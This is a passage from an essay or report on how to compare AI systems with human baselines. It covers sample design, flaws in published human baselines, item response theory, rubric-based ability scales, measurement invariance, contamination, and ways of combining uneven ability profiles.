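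Whether machines have caught up with people can also depend on whether the human standard is a team or the best individual. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best forecasting programs. As teams they were practically tied, with the professionals ahead by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question. But on a leaderboard of individuals, the top four were all people.

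Comparing one machine with a team differs from comparing it with one person, because the errors of a team's members partly cancel out. ForecastBench, another forecasting benchmark, compares models with the median prediction of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that it was unfair to compare a single model's forecast with this median. The comparison is a fair test of whether one model can replace a panel, but it understates how well the model does against a typical superforecaster.

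The highest standard is all of humanity together. This could mean that the machine must do every task that at least one person can do, or that it must match what people achieve through universities, companies and markets over many years. No examiner could measure either directly, and neither describes a human mind. Test designers should choose one of the lower standards and name it in the result.

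### DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol with three stages: test the machine, test people on the same tasks, and plot the machine's position among the people for each of the ten faculties. They set five requirements for the tasks:

- Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure shows where the machine is weak.
- The test questions should be held out, meaning that developers cannot see them or train on them.
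- An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
- The difficulty for people should vary. The tests should include things that people find easy and machines find hard, as well as tasks at the limits of human ability.
- The structure and format should vary, for example between multiple choice and open answers, text and images, and single questions and long exchanges. Otherwise, a quirk of one format could raise or lower every score.

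For the second stage, Burnell and colleagues want a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (the equivalent of American high school). They want to cover the full range of human ability, but they limit the sample to educated adults because they also want to know how a machine will do in real situations, which often require knowledge people acquire at school and develop fully only as adults. The participants should get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the machine.

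In the final stage, the examiner calculates what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A machine below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A machine above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many situations. A machine at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks in that case, because no practical sample includes the whole range of human ability.

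They also require an estimate of the uncertainty in each score and name three main sources of it. The tasks may be badly worded or too similar, they may not measure the intended faculty, and the machine may give different answers when it repeats the test. If the machine in the example scored 27 on one attempt and 33 on another, it would move from the 66th to the 95th percentile of the general sample.

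The choice of participants adds uncertainty too. With only 24 people in the general sample, the 95% confidence interval for the machine's percentile would run roughly from the 70th to the 93rd. With 1,000 people, it would run from the 82nd to the 86th. Estimating a percentile precisely therefore requires many more participants than most AI researchers have used.

### What published baselines leave out

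A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks as the machine. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the papers that introduced 101 benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. The other 21 stated the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, but the papers don't give enough detail to check.

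Language benchmarks have had similar problems. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) examined the sources behind claims in Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The Index reported that language models had outperformed people on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, but the papers behind some of the human scores did not report how many people had taken part or how much their results varied. The human baseline for a claim about image recognition was a single person.

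*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the human score on one of SuperGLUE's reading tasks was based on the majority answer of four people. Average pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour across tasks. Using a majority vote raises the human standard because it measures a small team rather than one person, while paying $3.60 an hour probably lowers it because people have little reason to read a difficult passage twice. It is therefore unclear what level of human performance a model has exceeded when its overall score passes the human one.

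Researchers are no more thorough when they ask people to rate AI-written texts. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports that 23% of such studies did not give the number of raters, and that the median among the rest was three raters. None of the researchers had calculated beforehand how many ratings they would need to detect a difference of a given size.

A well-described human baseline can still be too small. In *RAIL* (2026), a recent benchmark for understanding sound, 24 adults with normal hearing each answered 100 of 640 questions, and each question got two to five answers. This is enough for a rough average, but individual scores are hard to rank because people answered different questions. Percentiles would require many more people, preferably all answering the same questions.

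*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, requires information that would prevent many of these problems. Developers should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

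### When a different baseline changes the verdict

Kang and colleagues also measured how much testing conditions affect human scores. They took 960 questions from ten image benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. In the hardest condition, participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and they answered 66.9% correctly. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, and they answered 81.0% correctly. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the lower human score but only 6 beat the higher one, so whether the other seven outperformed people depended on the testing conditions.

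The easiest condition is the fairer comparison because most models receive the question and the image together. But even the scores from this condition may understate human ability. The images were at most 6.7 inches wide, and participants could not zoom in. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, they scored 60.6%, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. Among the questions that strong models got right and most people got wrong, 76% came from three benchmarks, including V\*, that supplied only 30% of the questions. People may have missed these questions because they could not see the details. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such images, which might leave fewer than six models ahead of them.

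ARC Prize's leaderboard listed human performance on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this meant only that at least two people had solved each puzzle, at least in part. About nine or ten people had tried each one, and on average fewer than five succeeded, so the typical tester scored about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with 52.9%, had already caught up, although the leaderboard made it seem about half as good as people. The leaderboard also gave a human score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1, but that was one person's result. The newer puzzles were much harder for people, but a reader comparing the two human scores would have concluded that they were slightly easier.

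A human baseline can also become outdated. In summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AI systems predicted later events, so the comparison relied on a statistical estimate of how the superforecasters would have done on those events. The institute warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new predictions in fall 2026. Baselines for questions with fixed answers become outdated more slowly, but they still do because people's knowledge and habits change.

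### Giving both sides equal conditions

A fair test may need different conditions for people and machines. A machine can answer 5,000 questions in a row without getting tired, while a person needs breaks. Cowley and colleagues recommend removing such disadvantages unless they are what the examiner wants to study. Fatigue belongs in the comparison if the claim is that a machine can monitor security cameras all night. For a claim about reasoning, the examiner should split the test into short sessions and vary the order of the questions, so that the same ones do not always come last.

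They also suggest leaving out questions that people find too difficult or frustrating. This keeps participants motivated, but it can bias the result. Suppose people solve 80% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, and a machine solves 60% of both. On a test with equal numbers of each, the machine scores higher than people, 60% to 45%. Removing the hard questions raises people's score to 80% and leaves the machine's at 60%. It would be better to keep the hard questions, spread them out and tell people that some will be beyond them.

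Instructions and practice often favor people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models sometimes have to answer without any examples. In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024), untrained students scored 81% on questions designed to expose GPT-4's weaknesses, even by majority vote. After training, they averaged 90% individually, or 92.5% without one student who had failed the qualifying test. They scored 97% when they later labeled the questions for the benchmark, but this is probably too high because the official answers were based initially on their labels. Untrained and trained people are both reasonable standards, but the machine should get comparable preparation.

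The amount and form of pay both influence how hard people try. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports that clear rules and higher pay both made people better at judging whether building entrances were accessible. People who took the ARC-AGI-2 test had 90 minutes and received $5 for each solved puzzle, on top of a fee for attending. Twenty minutes could earn them $5 on one hard puzzle or $20 on four easy ones. They could therefore make more money by skipping hard puzzles, so the scores may understate what they could have solved. An examiner could instead give everyone a fixed set of puzzles and pay for the total score.

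Burnell and colleagues say that people should have at least the same tools as the machine. If a model can run programs during a mathematics test, people should have a computer. But even with the same access, people who can't program would get little benefit from a programming tool. An examiner who wants to test thinking could take the tool away from both. If the test is meant to support a claim about work, people and the model should each have the tools they would normally use.

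Time is harder to equalize because a machine can do in a minute what takes a person an hour, or run a thousand copies of itself at once. A time limit that matches the real task is more meaningful than an equal number of minutes. A live broadcast needs its translation within seconds, for example, while a novel's translator has months. The examiner should report the time and cost for both sides, since a machine that reaches the human score at a hundred times the price is as accurate as people but less efficient.

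Machines also often get several attempts. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl objected that models often write several solutions and submit the one they judge best. She compared this to several students working separately and then choosing one answer to hand in. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

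A model that generates several answers and submits one still has to recognize the correct solution, and a single student can also try several approaches before choosing one. This method is fair if the model makes the choice itself and the examiner reports how much computation it used. Scoring every attempt and keeping the best is unfair, because that choice depends on knowing the right answer. The examiner should score only the answer the model submits, repeat the whole test several times and report the average.

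Excluding bad answers can create a similar advantage for people. For *AblationBench* (2025), 15 doctoral students in machine learning each planned experiments to find out which parts of a new method matter. The researchers excluded five of the plans for reasons such as proposing the wrong kind of experiment or leaving required fields blank. Removing people who did not try is reasonable, but misunderstanding the task should count as failing it, since examiners normally mark a machine's answer wrong when it misunderstands a question. The safest course is to set the exclusion rules beforehand, apply them to both sides, and report the human score with and without the excluded answers.

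*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which psychologists distinguish competence from performance when people fail a test, but researchers rarely do so when a language model fails.

### Participants from a few countries

Many well-known findings about people in general come from university students in a few rich countries. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that imitate participants in experiments, uses 12 classic studies from 1946 to 2007. All the participants came from Western countries, mainly the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. They were students in 11 of the studies and visitors to a public park in the other. The benchmark adds 36 later replications, a few from other cultures, but its makers warn that a high score does not show that an AI agent resembles people everywhere.

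Culture and language affect scores on even simple tests. Speakers of Chinese can usually repeat longer strings of digits than speakers of English, partly because Chinese number words take less time to say. A standard for working memory based only on English speakers would therefore be lower than one based only on Chinese speakers, although neither group necessarily has the better memory. The participants in Kang and colleagues' study were all fluent in English, and ARC Prize tested its players in one city.

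Burnell and colleagues call for a representative sample but don't specify which population it should represent. A sample that represents adults in the United States may be a poor guide to adults in India or Nigeria. Burnell and colleagues' education requirement also excludes more people in some countries than in others. Comparing a machine with people worldwide would require participants from many countries and tests adapted to their languages. The machine should also take the tests in every language, because a model trained on far more English than Swahili may score above the human median in English and below it in Swahili.

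### Participants who use AI

Researchers often recruit participants online because it is fast and cheap, but some participants let a chatbot answer for them. TechRound describes a survey of about 800 users of the recruitment website Prolific, in which nearly a third said they had used AI for at least some survey questions. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers online, and 44% reported signs of AI use in their data. They mostly looked for a typical writing style or suspiciously fast answers, but either sign can be misleading. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports an "alarming rate" of apparently automated answers in a Prolific study that had no protection against bots.

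The problem may be smaller in other studies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an analysis that found little sign of automated chatbots in online surveys so far. Two of its authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise the company, but an outside specialist called the work rigorous. The survey of Prolific users is compatible with this result because it concerned real people using AI for their answers, not automated chatbots. Since it asked whether they had ever done this, the share of AI answers in any one study could be much lower than a third.

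Even a minority of participants who copy a chatbot's answers can distort a human baseline. Suppose people score 60% unaided, a chatbot scores 90%, and three in ten participants copy its answers. The measured human score will be 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69%. A machine that scores 65% would then seem to be below human level, although it outscores unaided people. In a study of human-likeness, copied answers would instead make the machine seem more like people than it is. AblationBench told participants not to use AI, but this depends on their honesty. Supervised testing in person is safer but more expensive.

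For some claims, though, people who use AI are the right standard. Professional forecasters on Metaculus now use language models. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their predictions 24 to 28% more accurate. If a company says its system can replace forecasters, it should compare the system with forecasters who have such an assistant, because those are the people the system would replace.

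## Turning answers into measures of ability

A machine's score on a reasoning test depends partly on which questions the examiner chose. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, report one small open model's results on four benchmarks used to test reasoning. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and 59.1% on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy part and 13.3% on the hard part. To say how well this model reasons, an examiner has to infer its ability from its answers and show that the answers depend on that ability.

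### What a score is evidence of

Psychologists establish the construct validity of a reasoning test indirectly, because they can't check it against a known amount of reasoning the way one can check a thermometer in boiling water. They check that the questions cover the whole ability, that scores correlate with other tests of the same ability and much less with tests of other abilities, and that scores predict performance outside the test.

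A correlation between tests can mislead if nobody has validated the other tests either. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), describes a hypothetical benchmark called IntelliBench. Its makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on theirs. But all these scores might reflect only how much computation went into training the models. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to test such claims with predictions that would probably fail if the claims were false. For a reasoning test, an examiner could predict that giving a model an encyclopedia will hardly change its score, but that deleting a necessary premise from each question will lower it sharply.

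*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how well benchmark designers support their claims. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave a definition that most researchers accept | about 41% |
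| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Many benchmark designers took whatever questions were easy to get, which can bias a benchmark in ways they don't notice. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics contest that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not show how the model would handle larger numbers.

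Scores reported without margins of error are also hard to compare. If a model gets 73 out of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 82%, so another model that scores 79% may be no better.

The reviewers' percentages are approximate. When two reviewers judged the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. But errors of this size could not raise the 16% figure above half.

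### Ability minus difficulty

Psychometricians have a standard method, item response theory, for separating a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions, which they call items. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, applied to language models. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

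where θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 73%. A machine with an ability of 1 will therefore score about 73% on items with a difficulty of 0, and a machine with an ability of 3 will score the same on items with a difficulty of 2. On the easier items, the second machine would score 95%.

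A computer takes a table of everyone's right and wrong answers and finds the test-taker abilities and item difficulties that make those answers most probable. More elaborate models also estimate how sharply each item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and how easily someone can guess the answer.

These estimates depend on which test-takers and items are in the table. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change its result. Analysts usually fix the scale by setting the group's average ability to 0, so a model that scores 1 among the models of 2024 could score −2 among those of 2026 without having changed. Analysts can connect the two scales through items that both groups answered, if those items have kept their relative difficulty.

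The relative difficulty of test items varies a great deal between people and machines. Li and colleagues treated more than 20 models as students, estimated how hard each item was for them, and compared this with results from real students on medical, English and college admission tests. Many items that were hard for people were trivial for the models. The models were also poor at predicting which items students would find hard, with an average correlation of only 0.28. The difficulty calculated from the models' own answers matched the students' even less well. A scale based on one group's difficulties would therefore give misleading estimates of ability for the other.

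The choice of items matters just as much. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose model A gets 80% in chemistry and 60% in law, while model B gets 60% and 65%. Overall, B leads by 64% to 63%, although A is far better at chemistry and only slightly worse at law. Item response theory with a single ability has the same problem, because it also combines the two subjects into one number.

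It also needs a lot of data. According to *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), one method for shortening benchmarks relied on results from 319 models and another on more than 5,000. Both assume that future models will fail on the same items as past ones. An item that no model has tried has no estimated difficulty, so the method cannot predict which models will solve it.

Factor analysis has a similar weakness. The supplement to Zhou and colleagues' paper describes a 2023 study that found three factors behind language models' scores, while Ilić and Gignac found only one using a different set of models and benchmarks.

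### Rating what each item demands

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe, avoids this dependence by rating what each item requires. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels from 0 (not required) to 5 or above, with three examples per level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate rating from 0 to 100 describes how hard it is to guess the answer.

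The authors illustrate their scales with the Sally-Anne task, which might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, they intend each level to be ten times as selective as the one below, so that roughly one person in 1,000 can solve a level-4 item. But nearly every adult can solve the Sally-Anne task. The authors acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the scales properly. Until they do, a machine's ability level of 4 does not show how it compares with people.

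GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings. Five of the authors checked these by rating a sample of 900 themselves and discussing their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the ones they reached, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. People who had not written the paper would have provided a more independent check. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate how hard the items on a reading and writing test were. However, GPT-4o had detailed rubrics and an easier job, since it rated what an item requires and did not have to predict how many students would fail it.

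To measure one of a model's abilities, such as its knowledge of natural science, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They select the items for which no other demand is higher than the demand for that knowledge.
2. They calculate the model's success rate at each level.
3. They fit a falling curve to these rates.
4. They find the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's ability.

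Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, scored an ability of 4.3, based on 3,785 items, of which it got 62% right. If the researchers had repeated the hardest items many times, its percentage correct would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change its ability either. The method is less reliable for the highest abilities because the scales stop at level 5 and the battery has few good items that hard. An ability above 5 is therefore extrapolated from easier items.

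A 2025 preprint shows how to compare a system's abilities with an item's demands. For example, the system's first four abilities might be (1, 2, 4, 2) and the item's corresponding demands (0, 4, 1, 0).

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its surplus in the third does not help. Someone comparing only the averages would expect it to succeed, since the average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25. Raising the second ability to 4 would give the system about an even chance of success, and raising it further would make success likely.

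### How well the ratings predict success

For their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 models. Each program learned from its model's past results which combinations of demands led to failure. They then tested each program on new items using two measures. The first, AUROC, is the chance that an item the model solved had a higher predicted probability of success than an item it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The second is how far the predicted probabilities were from the actual success rates.

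| Items to be predicted | AUROC | Average error in probability |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A language model trained to predict success from the text of the items did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones, at 0.79, and it fell further behind on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore help most when a claim goes beyond the tested tasks, which is when an examiner most needs them. Even then, the prediction ranks one pair in four in the wrong order, and none of the 15 models is newer than early 2025.

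*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, says the predictions were about 88% accurate on new tasks. This figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks. AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions, and GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models.

*Scales++* provides some independent support. It used 16 of the scales to pick a varied sample of 0.25% of the items in six benchmarks, then predicted models' total scores from that sample with an average error of 3.2%. Predicting a total is easier than predicting single answers, but the result suggests that the ratings contain useful information about the items.

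### Benchmarks that measure something else

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether the 20 benchmarks measure what their makers claim. A benchmark for logical reasoning, for example, should contain items that vary widely in their logical demands and demand little of anything else. They required an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1 on the intended scales, and an average below 2 on all others. No benchmark did well on both standards.

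TempReason, for example, is meant to test reasoning about the order of events, but its items varied mainly in how much everyday knowledge they required, with an average level of 2.8. A model could fail because it did not know when something happened, even if it could put the dates in order. GPQA requires scientific knowledge, which also explains why the small model in the opening example did slightly worse on it than on the easy olympiad problems, even though those require more reasoning.

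Some of the other verdicts depend on the exact thresholds. The researchers conclude that MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, measures how well a model finds information in a text, but its average demand for attention is 2.0, exactly at the limit. A benchmark containing only level-3 logic puzzles would also fail because its demands do not vary, although it would measure logic well at that level. The demand profiles are more informative than the count of failures. Before anyone takes the test, a designer can use them to replace items that require too much specialist knowledge.

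### Whether a score means the same for people and machines

A test that measures reasoning well in people may measure something else in a machine. Sühr and colleagues compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

A test has measurement invariance if people and machines with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score. In symbols, *F*(*X* | ξ, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ), where *F* is the distribution of the scores *X*, ξ is the ability and *g* is the group (people or machines).

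In a simple model, a score equals α + λξ plus chance variation, where ξ is ability, α is the score at zero ability, and λ is the points added per unit of ability. Suppose λ is 10 for both groups, but α is 20 for people and 50 for machines, because machines have read many similar questions. Ignoring chance variation, a score of 70 then corresponds to an ability of 5 for a person and 2 for a machine. If λ also differed, the same gap between scores would correspond to different gaps in ability in the two groups.

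Psychometricians estimate α and λ separately for each group and test whether they differ. They can also look for single items that work differently across groups. Suppose that among test-takers who got 30 of 40 items right, 80% of people but only 30% of machines solved item 12. That item probably requires something besides the common ability. This check works only if the total score matches the groups fairly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes the same difficulty with translated benchmarks, where the language affects a model's overall performance as well as single items. It is also unclear which machines to sample. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many derive from the same few originals, so they are hardly independent test-takers.

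The clearest documented failure involves a personality questionnaire in which many statements come in opposite forms, such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". Scorers reverse the answers to one form, so a test-taker who answers 4 out of 5 to both gets a 4 and a 2, an average of 3. Human averages run from about 2.9 to 3.7, so a machine that agrees with everything can seem to have an ordinary personality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) recounts how researchers gave the questionnaire to three language models and found a strong tendency to agree in this way. The models' answers also lacked the five groups of related answers that appear in human data, although a standard check of the questionnaire's consistency gave good results.

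Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving machines human tests and develop new tests for machines. They also present an opposing view from the machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt, who argues that benchmarks have driven progress because they rank models reliably, and the ranking often stays the same on new data. Sühr and colleagues accept this argument for models trained on the same data, but it does not extend to comparisons with people.

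Without human tests, examiners could not say whether a machine has reached human level. They can keep using these tests if they limit their conclusions to what the tests support. They can report that a machine answered more questions correctly than 84% of adults without assuming invariance, but they need evidence of invariance to conclude that it reasons better than those adults or will outperform them on other reasoning tasks.

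### Other ways to score 73%

The table gives three invented cases in which the score is misleading.

| How the machine answers | Score |
|---|---|
| It knows 64% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options | 64 + 36 / 4 = 73% |
| It remembers 40% of the items from training and can solve 55% of the others | 40 + 0.55 × 60 = 73% |
| Each item has ten easy steps, and it gets each step right 97% of the time | 0.97¹⁰ = 74% |

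Guessing distorts the comparison if people and machines do it differently. A person who knows 64% of the answers and leaves the rest blank scores nine points less than the machine in the first row. The examiner can tell everyone to answer every question, or ask for open answers, which are harder to grade. Adding more options also helps, since the machine would score about 68% with ten options instead of four.

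Zhou and colleagues use the term "amalgamation" for combining many easy steps into one item. Benchmark designers often do this to make a saturated test hard again. If an item contains ten simple additions and only a perfect answer counts, a person who gets each addition right 97% of the time will fail about a quarter of the items, while a machine that gets each right 99.9% of the time will fail about 1%. Both can add, so the gap in their scores reflects reliability. Reliability matters in a long job, so an examiner may well want to measure it, but it should have its own score, which requires grading each step separately.

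Contamination makes an item easier for a machine without making it easier for people. A machine may gain this advantage from a translation of the question, a discussion of its solution or a very similar problem, even if it has not seen the question itself. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower form, in which developers keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark until those methods suit the benchmark better than the ability it is meant to measure. Chollet warned that programmers can also build in the solution. His early example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program whose author worked out how to solve one type of intelligence-test problem and coded the method.

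### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to keep the items private. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some items from every benchmark and adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to the published ones. Developers can search for the string and remove files that contain it from their training data, but this works only if they cooperate and nobody has copied the questions without the string. Outsiders cannot check private items for errors or bias, however. Private items can also leak, because human participants may talk about them and testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to the company that made it.

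Rewording published items, which Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest, takes less work. It detects memorized answers, but a model that has memorized the method will still succeed. Rewording can also accidentally make a question harder, so a lower score does not prove contamination. When researchers wrote new questions similar to GSM8K's, models did significantly worse on them, which Bean and colleagues consider a likely sign of contamination.

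Giving both versions to people makes such a result easier to interpret. Suppose a machine scores 73% on the public items and 55% on the new ones, while people score 70% and 60%. People lost ten points because the new items are harder. The machine lost 18, so the other eight may be due to contamination. This is a rough estimate, because the changes might not affect people and machines equally.

A computer can generate new items for every test, so nobody can have seen them before. But if the computer only changes the numbers in a fixed template, a developer can train a model on a million examples from the same template. Language models can write more varied items. Bean and colleagues advise checking these for contamination too, since a language model may reproduce questions from its training data.

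The main expense is measuring how hard the new items are for people. The medical licensing data that Li and colleagues used include answers from more than 300 students per item. At 300 answers per item, calibrating 500 new items takes 150,000 answers. If each answer took one minute and people were paid $15 an hour, this would cost $37,500 every time the examiner replaced the items, not counting pay for the people who write and check them.

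Language models are not reliable enough to replace human test-takers. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how well they do so varies widely between subjects and tests. Ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 items. Rubric ratings like ADeLe's are a cheaper way to place new items on an existing scale, and examiners could check the ratings by testing a small sample of the items on people.

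An outside auditor, which DeepMind's protocol also requires, can make private items more trustworthy. The auditor can check the questions, run the test and confirm that the company did not choose among several results. This costs money, and an auditor who depends on the company for payment or access may hesitate to publish a bad result. To prevent leaks, the auditor needs a way to run the model without the company recording the questions. This is easy with downloadable weights but requires a special agreement for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Even an auditor with access to the training data could miss a paraphrased test question among trillions of words. The auditor can publish each set of items after its last use so other researchers can look for mistakes, but must then pay for a new set.

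## Deciding when a machine has reached or passed human level

Machines have been overtaking people one ability at a time. Calculators passed people at arithmetic decades ago, and a chess computer beat the world champion in 1997. In 2025, judges mistook GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they recognized real people as human. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed. But GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and no later score has been published. Deciding when a machine has reached human level therefore requires a rule for combining the abilities.

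### How uneven a system is

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how jagged a system's profile is. For each task, they subtract the human mean from the system's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They suggest capping the result, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one very large advantage does not dominate the measure. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of these capped values. It is 0 when the capped value is the same for every task, whether the system is above or below the human mean.

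The Google DeepMind researchers illustrate the method with two of the company's models and two tasks. One task is AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 problems.

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20, or +1.99 | 14.25, or +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41%, or −1.02 | 75%, or +0.47 |
| Average of the two | | | +0.49 | +1.38 |
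| *J* | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Even with only two tasks, the date when machines pass human level depends on the rule used to decide. Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the human mean when its scores on the two tasks were averaged, but below it on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro was above the human mean on both tasks. A rule based on the average therefore puts the date one model generation earlier than a rule based on the weakest ability.

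*J* also depends on which people the models are compared with. The AIME figures come from students good enough to enter the contest, whereas the puzzle figures come from ordinary adults. Ordinary adults can solve hardly any AIME problems, so comparing the models with them would probably raise both models' mathematics scores to the cap of 3. *J* would then be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

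Béchard points out in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that people have jagged, or uneven, abilities too. Morris and colleagues therefore call a system smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether jaggedness is a basic property of AI or an artifact of comparing it with people. If machines set the standard, people would look jagged, since they recognize faces easily but can't multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads. The comparison with people is still useful because a claim of human-level intelligence is a claim about how a machine compares with them.

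Morris and colleagues define a system's level of AGI by its floor, the level of general ability it reaches in every area, and treat its strengths as spikes above that floor. They warn that a system with high enough spikes could transform parts of the economy long before its floor reaches human level. They also suggest that systems with uneven abilities will tend to complement human workers, who can cover for the systems' weaknesses, while a system with even abilities might replace workers suddenly once it costs less than they do. Both ideas are hypotheses, but they are a reason to track the spikes as well as the floor.

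### What each totaling rule assumes

GPT-5's domain scores in 2025 were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of ten, which add up to the published 57%. The table applies other rules to the same scores, then repeats the calculation with the memory storage score raised from 0 to 3. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses this change to simulate a future model.

| Rule | GPT-5 | With memory storage at 3 | Assumption about weaknesses |
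|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 60% | Any strength can make up for any weakness |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% | Strengths can make up for a moderate weakness, but not for a complete lack |
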